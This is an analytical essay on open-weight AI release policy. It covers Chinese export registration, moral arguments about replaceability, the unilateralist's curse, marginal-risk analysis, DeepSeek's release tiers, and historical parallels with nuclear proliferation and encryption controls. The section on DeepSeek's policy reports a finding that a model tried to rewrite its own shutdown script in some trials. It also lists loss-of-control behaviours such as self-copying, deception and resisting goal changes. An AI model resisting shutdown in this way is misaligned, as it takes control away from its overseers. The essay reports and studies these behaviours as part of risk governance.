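The policy's registration requirement took effect immediately and applies until the final catalogue is in force. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or come under foreign ownership or control. According to Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), they have to name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate its value. These requirements suit a sale to a known buyer much better than the release of a file that anyone can download. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

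On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and had completed open releases and overseas licensing. The new duty to register therefore did not stop two leading laboratories from publishing. Yuyuan Tantian also said that companies could carry on with their commercial plans as usual, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described the registrations as state approval, but the temporary rule requires only registration, so the announcement does not show that officials tested the models or judged them safe.

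Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. It is unclear whether the ministries have since changed the draft or set a date for adopting it.

### A choice for Beijing and a fact for Washington

Beijing chooses to let Chinese laboratories release their models. It has authority over the companies, a register of their models and now a draft licensing system. A ban would probably stop most releases, though an employee could still leak a model's weights. The laboratories publish under their own names because they want customers and recognition, and they could not easily do that if the state forbade it.

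Washington has more reason to take these releases as given. American law cannot stop Moonshot from publishing a model in China, just as Australia cannot lift North Korea's restrictions on emigration in Lawford-Smith's example. The United States could forbid its own companies to use Chinese models or order Hugging Face to remove them, but foreign users could get copies elsewhere. An American official who plans to secure hospitals against the next Kimi model is right to assume that Moonshot will publish it. A Chinese official who assumed the same would partly be predicting what their own government will do.

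The laboratories affect one another in the same way. DeepSeek chose to publish R1, so Z.AI had to compete with a model whose weights were public. Z.AI then published its own models, which made it harder for the next company to sell a closed one.

Washington still has some influence over what Beijing decides. China's commerce ministry said in October that China wanted to work with other countries against the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. The two governments could discuss release rules in their new dialogue on advanced AI. Under an agreement not to publish models with certain hacking or biological skills, each government would have to control only its own companies. The United States would have something to offer, because American companies publish open models too.

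American chip controls slow the training of Chinese models, so the models that Chinese laboratories publish are probably weaker than they would otherwise be. But if the laboratories publish partly because they have too few chips to serve their own customers, tighter controls give them more reason to keep publishing.

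## The argument that someone else will release it anyway

A developer that publishes a powerful model, whether Meta or a Chinese laboratory, can usually name another that would soon have published something similar. If every developer reasons this way, each will treat the spread of AI as outside its control, even though the developers' own decisions cause much of that spread.

### Whether it matters who does it

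The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the world would be better without such research, but says that somebody else would take the job if he refused. Philosophers now often call this the replaceability argument.

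Anyone who judges actions by their consequences has to take this argument seriously. If a scientist refused to build a weapon and the same weapon appeared on the same day anyway, his refusal would protect nobody. But that is rarely quite what would happen. His replacement might be slower or less able, and his refusal might encourage others to refuse. In AI, "someone else will release it" could mean next week or in two years, and defenders can use the extra time.

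Two years before Glover's paper, Bernard Williams described a harder case. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. He opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm, so refusing would make things worse. Williams objected to any moral theory that makes it obvious George should accept, because such a theory ignores the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do. AI companies often put themselves in George's position when they say that a careful developer should lead so that a careless one does not.

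Derek Parfit gave a different reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made any difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. On this view, ten developers that publish the same dangerous model cannot all excuse themselves by pointing to the other nine.

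Parfit's reply is about blame, so a developer could accept it and still doubt that withholding a model would protect anyone. Whether withholding it would protect anyone depends on how likely the other developers are to publish.

### A calculation with ten developers

Suppose n developers each have a model with the same dangerous capability, and each will publish its weights within a year with probability p. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

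1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten developers each independently have a 10 percent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. The table shows how this figure changes if some developers abstain or follow a rule that cuts their chance of publishing to 1 percent.

| Situation | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| Ten developers at 10% each | 65% |
| One abstains, nine at 10% | 61% |
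| A rule holds five to 1%, five stay at 10% | 44% |
| A rule holds nine to 1%, one stays at 10% | 18% |
| A rule holds all ten to 1% | 10% |

The fall from 65 to 61 percent is a fair measure of what a campaigner achieves by persuading one developer to abstain, and it seems to support the replaceability argument. The developer itself, however, is choosing between a 100 percent chance of release if it publishes and a 61 percent chance if it withholds the model. Its restraint therefore has a 39 percent chance of keeping the capability out of public hands for the year. If the other nine stayed just as likely to publish in later years, that restraint would have an even chance of delaying release by at least nine months.

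The argument does succeed with other numbers. If each of the other nine has a 50 percent chance of publishing within the year, one developer's restraint has only a 0.2 percent chance of preventing a release. Even then, a rule binding all ten could work, so replaceability is a better argument against relying on individual restraint than against control in general. The third row roughly represents an American rule that cannot bind Chinese laboratories, and it achieves less than half of what a rule binding everyone would.

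The formula's weakest assumption is that developers decide independently. A first release can make others more likely, as DeepSeek's R1 did. Decisions may also share a cause. If all ten developers followed the same government signal, so that either all published or none did, the chance of a release would be 10 percent instead of 65.

### The unilateralist's curse

So far p has stood for any reason to publish, including greed and carelessness. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group can do harm even if all its members mean well. In one of its examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Publishing the discovery might help people to develop defences or to make a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one member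 disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

The developer with the most favourable opinion of publishing effectively makes the decision, and is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. Suppose a release would do harm, with a value of −1, and each developer's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If developers publish whenever their estimate is above zero, a single developer would publish by mistake 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one does so is 58 percent with five developers and 82 percent with ten.

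Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should share their evidence, defer to a group decision, or allow for the possibility that their own estimate is the most optimistic. In the example, ten developers could bring the chance of a harmful release back down to 16 percent if each published only when its estimate was above about 1.1. This higher bar would prevent very few good releases. If the true value were +1, the chance that at least one of the ten would publish would still be over 99 percent.

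These results assume that any one developer can act alone, that all of them want the same outcome, and that their errors are largely independent. The first assumption fits open-weight releases well. The second does not, because a company that expects to gain customers from a release has a motive to overestimate how much the release benefits everyone else. The third is doubtful too, since developers use many of the same public tests. If developers share errors, their number matters less, but a good release may never happen if they all overestimate the danger.

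The curse can also work in reverse. If any one of several regulators can block a release, the most pessimistic of them decides, and useful models may stay closed. Wrongly blocking a release is usually easier to correct than allowing a harmful one.

### Marginal risk and where it goes wrong

Developers often defend a release by saying that the model adds little to what people can already do, and seldom by saying outright that somebody else would have done the same. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, introduced marginal-risk analysis, which is based on the first argument, to the debate about open weights.

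*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' method. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, and assesses how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then gives evidence of the risk that publishing the weights would add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies of the dangers of open models, they found the evidence lacking in many cases. They did identify some new dangers, such as fine-tuned models that make sexual images of specific people without their consent.

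This is sensible reasoning for a single release. Withholding a model does not reduce the danger from models people have already downloaded, so that danger is no reason to withhold it. The method also requires a fair comparison with closed models, whose safeguards users sometimes bypass. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere, but note that most evaluations still do not make the comparison systematically.

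If a developer turns the method into a standing rule and measures each new model against the best open one, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose 100 novices attempt a dangerous laboratory procedure, and 10 succeed with help from the best open model. The rule allows any new open model that raises that number by no more than three. The next release raises it to 13, which becomes the new baseline. Later releases, perhaps from different companies, raise it to 16, 19 and 22, and the tenth raises it to 40. Each release complies, although the rule would have forbidden a single jump from 10 to 40.

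The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that small marginal risks could add up in this way until somebody released an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that using existing models as the baseline could make the total risk grow exponentially. For example, if each release were 20 percent more dangerous than the last, ten releases would multiply the danger by about six. The paper calls the practice a slippery slope for open weights in particular, because their release is permanent.

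Glover's paper includes an example with the same structure. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers all go hungry. If each bandit had taken one whole bowl instead, each would clearly have harmed someone. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a share of the total harm, even if that share is too small to notice by itself.

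Supporters of marginal analysis can reply that defences improve between releases. Kapoor and colleagues say that an analysis should anticipate this, and open models can help build the defences. If better screening of laboratory orders stopped three more novices with each release, the number succeeding would stay at 10. But nobody could know this without measuring the total as well as the latest increase.

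### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, including when it would withhold a model's weights. The policy uses both comparisons with rival models and limits that apply regardless of rivals, so it shows how a developer might deal with the cumulative problem.

It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation includes persuading or deceiving large numbers of people or influential decision-makers. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (Zhao, 2026), loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. It includes a model copying or improving itself, deceiving people, seeking power, or resisting changes to its goals.

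In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A finding that the model doesn't tend to do it is less reassuring when the weights are open, because retraining can change a model's tendencies.

DeepSeek approves downloadable weights separately from its website and API. Before it publishes any weights, it must test the model in all four areas without the filters that protect the online service. This matters because the filters can affect the results. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Concordia AI found a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of trials without the provider's safeguards and in 12 percent with filters active. Testing without filters is still milder than the hostile retraining that OpenAI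 carried out on gpt-oss.

DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers in each area. An overall ranking would not be enough, since a model that is mediocre at most things could still be among the best at hacking.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
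| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

DeepSeek's red lines are limits on risk based on a framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) describes five kinds, defined by where someone would use the model, who poses the threat, and what the model enables them to do.

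According to Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek's analysis must record the severity and likelihood of each harm, the uncertainty of the estimates, and the marginal and cumulative contribution to the risk. At L2, DeepSeek must prioritize safeguards that still work after release. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data would qualify, but a filter on DeepSeek's servers would not. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

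The committee that approves releases at L2 and above has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. The teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that manage releases, but the committee includes people with a commercial interest in publishing.

The red lines are the main protection against a series of releases that are each more dangerous than the last. Every new model in the laboratory example is more dangerous than the best open one, so each would be in L2 or L3 and need a red-line analysis. If the red line were 20 successful novices out of 100, DeepSeek could publish the model that raised the number to 19 but not the one that raised it to 22, however small the increase. Recording the cumulative contribution should also make the rise harder to overlook.

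L1 leaves a gap, however. If another laboratory published the model that reached 22, a DeepSeek model that reached 21 would fall into L1 and need neither a red-line analysis nor committee approval, even though it was above the red line. The tiers would therefore let one reckless release lower the requirements for everything slightly weaker, much as the replaceability argument implies they should. An ordinary evaluation might still catch the problem, and DeepSeek has said that it will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. DeepSeek could close the gap by requiring a red-line analysis whenever the strongest open model was itself near or above a red line.

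Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether DeepSeek kept to its red lines. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. Its model cards, the descriptions it publishes with each model, must at least list the risks DeepSeek assessed and explain why it released the model.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek remains committed to open weights. But on 4 December, Guancha noticed that the policy document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. Guancha's report gives no reason, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek has withdrawn the policy, is revising it, or still applies it internally.

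### Promises that depend on rivals

Several American developers have written the replaceability argument into their safety frameworks more openly. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. The reason given was that Anthropic would then add only slightly to the risk. Anthropic promised that if it did this, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk had become and press the US government to regulate.

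OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a similar clause with more conditions. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI would confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was vaguer. It said some safeguards do society little good unless all the relevant companies adopt them, and that Google's adoption might depend on what others did.

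There is a reasonable case for such clauses. A company that kept expensive safeguards after its rivals had dropped them might lose customers without making anyone much safer, and would then have less influence over the industry. But if several companies have such clauses, one company's decision to weaken its safeguards can lead all the others to do the same. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than its rival, but this still allows it to weaken its safeguards further if the rival does.

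Meta's framework of the same month reserved its highest risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. By that definition, a model could leave the category simply because another company had released an equally dangerous one.

European rules take a safer approach to comparing models. A template for safety frameworks from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, draws mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and includes a section on "similarly safe or safer models". Under the code, a company can do less testing if its model is no more dangerous than an earlier one, unless there is good reason to think the earlier model's own risks are unacceptable. A company therefore could not use a rival's reckless release as the reference. The same condition would close the gap in DeepSeek's L1.

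Other Chinese developers are also becoming more cautious about what they publish. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have recently said they will reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models to make open releases safer. If they do, DeepSeek will have less reason to assume that one of them would publish a dangerous hacking model anyway.

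## Predictions that nuclear weapons would spread to dozens of states

In the early 1960s, many scientists and officials expected countries to build nuclear weapons more or less as soon as they could, but most countries that could build them never did. A developer that expects somebody else to release a dangerous model is making a similar prediction.

### What the forecasters said

C. P. Snow, an English novelist and scientist, warned in 1960 that "China and several other states" would have "a stock of nuclear bombs" within six years at most. The political scientist John Mueller collects this and many similar warnings in *Atomic Obsession*. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote at about the same time that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted doing so.

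The National Planning Association, an American research group, published *The Nth Country Problem and Arms Control* in the same year. The "Nth country" was the next country to get the bomb. The study compared countries' industry and technology and concluded that 12 of them could each produce two to four plutonium bombs within five years. Eight more lacked only trained people, and another six lacked only money. The study explained its method, which almost no other forecaster did, according to *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a survey of sixty years of nuclear forecasts. Even so, none of its three lists included Israel, which had nuclear weapons by the end of the decade.

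American intelligence analysts began regular reviews of nuclear proliferation in 1957. According to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), they first thought it nearly certain that more and more countries would obtain nuclear weapons over the next decade, but they dropped that general prediction a year later. In February 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Kennedy that at least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within ten years. He thought many more might follow as bombs became two to five times cheaper to make.

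Kennedy made the best-known forecast a month later, when a reporter asked whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests. In *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963), he said he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful," there might be "10 nuclear powers instead of 4, and by 1975, 15 or 20". He added that a president in the 1970s might face "a world in which 15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Yusuf reports this as a prediction of 15 to 25 new nuclear states, but Kennedy gave the total and made it conditional on the test-ban talks failing.

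The forecasts became gloomier after China tested a bomb in October 1964. The British writer Leonard Beaton had argued in 1962 that the right incentives could hold countries back, but in 1966 he suggested there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. After India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to follow.

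| Forecast | What it foresaw | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, 1960 | China and several other states with bombs by 1966 | China alone |
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 more states able to build bombs by 1965 | France and China had tested them |
| McNamara, 1963 | At least eight new nuclear states by 1973 | China and Israel |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 10 nuclear states by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975 | Six, then seven counting India |
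| Beaton, 1966 | Up to 32 nuclear states by 1995 | Eight, counting undeclared arsenals |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more states with the potential and incentive | Pakistan, and South Africa for a time |

Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Sweden also ran a secret weapons research programme in the 1950s and 1960s but dropped it. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Yusuf calculates that there would be at least 19 nuclear powers if every country that forecasters once considered a leading suspect had built the bomb.

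### Ability and desire

Yusuf argues that the forecasts were exaggerated mainly because forecasters confused a country's ability to build a bomb with its desire for one. Healey's remark was already doubtful when he made it, because by Beaton's own reckoning Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957, and it had not done so.

In his memo, McNamara also rated how much countries wanted the bomb, and these ratings were a better forecast than the one people remember. He rated only five countries moderate or higher: France, China, Israel, Egypt and West Germany. Ten years later, the first three had nuclear weapons. None of the countries he rated lower did, although India and South Africa built them afterwards.

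Analysts sometimes underestimated determined governments. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first bomb in mid-1953, and repeated that date five days before the actual test in August 1949. In 1957 analysts did not expect a Chinese test until after 1967. They later brought the date forward, but wrongly expected China's first bomb to use plutonium instead of enriched uranium.

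Even with good information about a country, analysts could not reliably predict what its leaders would decide. In 1963 they expected Israel to try to make a weapon within several years unless outside pressure deterred it. In 1964 they wrongly thought that Israel had not yet decided to make one, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* (2012). In the same 1964 estimate, they gave India a better than even chance of deciding to build weapons within a few years. India tested a device in 1974 but did not declare itself a nuclear power until 1998.

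### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to test how much protection secrecy gave. It hired three physicists, D. A. Dobson, D. N. Pipkorn and R. W. Selden, who had recently finished their doctorates and, according to the Nuclear Museum, had little or no experience of nuclear physics. It asked them to design a bomb with a militarily significant yield, using only unclassified literature.

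The physicists could ask the laboratory to run experiments, but only with publicly available techniques. They needed security clearances to work on their own ideas because American law made most information about nuclear explosives secret, no matter who produced it.

Within three years the physicists had a credible design. The National Security Archive (2025) reports the experiment's conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. But the project did not cover engineering or manufacture, and the physicists never had to obtain nuclear material. By the international inspectors' standard measure, one warhead takes about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. A country has to build an enrichment plant to get the uranium, or a reactor and a separation plant to get the plutonium.

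Secrecy therefore cannot explain why so few states had nuclear weapons. By 1967 a few capable graduates could work out the design from a library, yet between the start of the experiment and 1975 only two states acquired nuclear weapons, apart from China, whose programme was already well advanced.

### Why so few countries built the bomb

The difficulty of making nuclear material helps to explain why no terrorist group has built a bomb and why many poorer countries never tried. It explains much less about rich countries. In 1963, American analysts estimated that a minimal programme, making two plutonium bombs a year, would cost no more than $180 million, or a little under $1 billion in 2005 money. Sweden and West Germany could have paid that. But *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961) put the cost of a moderate programme of sophisticated weapons, with the means to deliver them,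 in the billions. It also described decisions to start a programme as "profoundly influenced by psychological, political, and military considerations".

Alliances gave some countries a reason not to build nuclear weapons. In 1960 analysts expected West Germany, Japan, Canada and Australia to prefer American protection to their own bomb, as long as they trusted that protection. The United States also kept nuclear weapons in Europe that its allies could use in a world war. But Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral and had no such guarantee, didn't build nuclear weapons either. In Sweden, public opposition to nuclear weapons grew while the armed forces were still pressing for them.

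The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let inspectors check their civilian nuclear sites. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) credits a robust nonproliferation system with holding the number of nuclear states to nine, but warns that AI could help governments hide new programmes from inspectors.

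Threats may have deterred some governments, but they did not stop China. American officials seriously considered bombing its nuclear sites, perhaps together with the Soviet Union, which showed little interest.

Mueller thinks most countries had little use for the bomb. He points out that President Kennedy expected China to dominate South-East Asia as soon as it had one. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, predicted instead that China would avoid rash military action and nuclear blackmail, and Mueller thinks events proved him right. Heisbourg, in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be*, thinks the lack of nuclear use since 1945 has made people too relaxed about past proliferation. Either could be right about the danger, but for explaining restraint, it matters more that many governments expected to gain little from a bomb.

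These reasons are hard to separate. West Germany might have badly wanted a bomb if the United States had withdrawn its protection, so American policy was part of the reason it did not.

### Were the forecasts wrong, or did the warnings work?

A warning can look false afterwards because people took it seriously enough to prevent what it predicted. Kennedy's forecast can be defended this way, since he qualified it with "unless we are successful" and was arguing for a treaty meant to keep it from coming true.

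Kennedy was only partly successful. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. France and China did not join. In 1975, the number of nuclear states was less than half the lower of his figures for that year, and a partial ban is unlikely to explain all of that difference.

Three months after Kennedy spoke, and five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, his own government's *National Intelligence Estimate NIE 4-63* (1963) concluded that there would be no widespread proliferation over the next ten years. Yusuf treats this estimate as repeating McNamara's forecast, perhaps because it examined much the same countries, but its general conclusion was the opposite. Analysts with access to secret information therefore thought the alarming figures were too high even before the treaty, the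 main remedy, existed. They may have assumed that American protection of allies would continue, so their forecast does not show that the spread would have stayed limited without any effort to prevent it.

The warnings could have slowed the spread only if governments acted on them, and the evidence that they did is mixed. Yusuf thinks Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, may have pursued arms control partly because analysts had said that it would slow the spread. A committee that Johnson set up after the Chinese test warned in 1965 that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return", and the treaty followed three years later. But Kennedy's administration also hinted that it might weaken its promises to defend allies, while analysts were saying that those promises kept allies from building bombs. Heisbourg adds that governments never made stopping the spread their overriding aim.

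The histories of individual countries are better evidence of whether warnings helped than the totals are. A warning could have helped to stop a country that gave up a weapons programme under outside pressure, or one that didn't seek weapons because it had a security guarantee. It is a much less plausible explanation for why a neutral country never started a programme. Yusuf notes that most of the countries on the lists never began one.

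The CIA's 1975 list is also evidence that government responses were not the only reason the forecasts failed. Its analysts knew about the treaty and the alliances and still named ten countries, of which only Pakistan has nuclear weapons today. American pressure may have held back some of the others. But forecasters kept overestimating the spread after the main controls were in place, so they probably misjudged what governments wanted and also underestimated what controls could do.

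Forecasters' pessimism also affected which policies looked realistic. In 1975 the CIA thought the best option was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". In *Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) argues more generally that experts who shared one view of nuclear history could imagine doing more of the same, or doing it faster, but little that was new.

### What the controls cost

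The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and asked all others to go without. The Australian scholar Hedley Bull had predicted in 1961 that countries would resist making such a division permanent. India never joined, and officially justified its own bomb by calling the treaty unfair. The nuclear powers' slow progress towards disarmament made the complaint more persuasive.

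Concern about proliferation also hurt civilian nuclear power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty protects countries' access to it, but the same plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so experts increasingly wanted to restrict that access. The physicist John Holdren, who thought the world needed nuclear energy, accepted that its prospects would remain bleak until the risk of military use was much smaller.

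Alliances were also dangerous, because the United States had promised to risk nuclear war to defend other countries. In the early 1960s, a congressional committee worried that rebels in an allied country might seize American weapons stationed there. Fear of proliferation later contributed to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, but no nuclear weapons were found there.

### How AI differs

The technical obstacles to the spread of AI are weaker than those to the spread of nuclear weapons. The Livermore physicists could write down a bomb design but could not copy plutonium, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy the model itself. Training a frontier model also takes scarce equipment, but its cost falls much faster than the cost of a bomb. McNamara worried about bombs becoming two to five times cheaper. If the cost of training a given model falls threefold a year, it drops by a factor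 of five in about 18 months.

Political restraint is also harder when the technology is useful. A country without nuclear weapons gives up nothing that its citizens use every day. The AI models that could help an attacker also write software and answer medical questions. Few developers will forgo the dangerous skills unless they can separate them from the useful ones. Nuclear alliances offer a more hopeful parallel. The United States protected its allies without handing over control of its weapons, and an AI company can sell access to a model without handing over the weights. Allies and customers will accept such arrangements only if they trust the supplier not to abandon them.

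The nuclear powers caused some of the spread themselves. From 1953 the American Atoms for Peace programme helped other countries build reactors, and by the late 1970s many people saw civilian nuclear energy as a convenient route to a bomb. France gave Israel substantial help, and China did the same for Pakistan. But each of these suppliers helped particular countries and could stop. The Soviet Union, for example, stopped helping China, although China still built a bomb without that help.

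An open-weight release has neither of those limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to stop North Korea but still held for nearly every other country, whereas a single violation of a ban on publishing a dangerous model could make the ban ineffective almost everywhere.

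## Encryption, cloning and printed guns: other technologies said to be unstoppable

Encryption software resembles AI weights more closely than nuclear weapons do, because anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of digits, can read it. In the 1990s the US government tried to slow its spread and eventually gave up. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite that episode as a warning against AI nonproliferation. Human cloning and downloadable guns have spread much less than encryption, though people also confidently predicted that no law could stop them.

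### How the United States tried to control encryption

For most of the twentieth century, governments and armies had strong encryption almost to themselves. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by opponents of encryption controls, dates the end of this near-monopoly to 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and keeps secret a second key that unscrambles it. Strangers can therefore write to each other privately without first sharing a secret key.

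No law limited the use of encryption within the United States, so the government relied on export rules. It classed encryption as a munition and generally let companies export it only with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 (2^16) times as long as trying every 40-bit key.

According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the export rules were meant to delay the spread of encryption, and senior intelligence officials accepted that they would read fewer foreign messages in the long run. The rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, because few companies wanted to make two versions of a product. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in American shops, but far more Americans used the weaker, downloadable version.

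In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. A Senate bill at the time included a non-binding resolution that the government should have a way into encrypted equipment. Zimmermann wrote in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, prepared for a 1996 court case, that he gave PGP away "to inoculate the body politic" before encryption could become illegal. It soon spread abroad. Customs officers investigated him for three years under export law, but prosecutors never charged him. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* called the law unenforceable because the technology was already circulating worldwide.

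In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly. Under an arrangement known as key escrow, two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key and release its part to investigators with a court order. Companies objected to the government holding the keys, and in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. The administration then proposed that private firms hold the keys. From the end of 1996, companies could export encryption of any strength if it included such a system. They could also export 56-bit products without one if they promised to develop one within two years.

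The National Research Council's committee, most of whose members had access to classified information, found that export controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption around the world. American companies dominated the software market, and very few foreign ones built encryption into everyday programs. But the committee noted that Americans seldom used encryption either, so a lack of interest probably explained some of the delay. Major powers could also make their own encryption.

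The National Research Council's committee considered wide private use of encryption "inevitable in the long run". It still recommended relaxing the controls gradually, not abolishing them, to "buy time" for intelligence agencies to adapt.

Opponents of the controls answered with lists of foreign products. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobby group, helped pay for the survey. Such lists are better evidence of what people could buy than of what they used. The National Research Council had looked at brochures for some products on an earlier list and found that one British program accepted a password of a single character. However, the Council did not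 think comparable American products were any better on average. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* and found products from 55 countries.

### Why the controls ended

In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any strength to private customers. Sales to most foreign governments still needed a licence, and seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained off limits.

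Officials retreated only partly because strong encryption was impossible to contain. Nobody could recall PGP, and a determined foreigner could get strong encryption, but officials mainly wanted to slow its everyday use, and the controls had some success at that. Faster computers did more damage to the policy by making the permitted keys easy to break, so that any limit low enough to help American spies also left honest customers exposed to thieves. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations, and by January 1997 the time was down to 3.5 hours. In 1998 a privacy group showed that breaking a 56-bit key cost less than $250,000.

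The courts put pressure on the government but did not force it to act. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked whether he could publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence, even for his academic paper. He sued and won, and in May 1999 an appeals panel upheld the ruling by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as economists use graphs. She also objected that officials had unlimited discretion over licences and that applicants could not appeal to a court.

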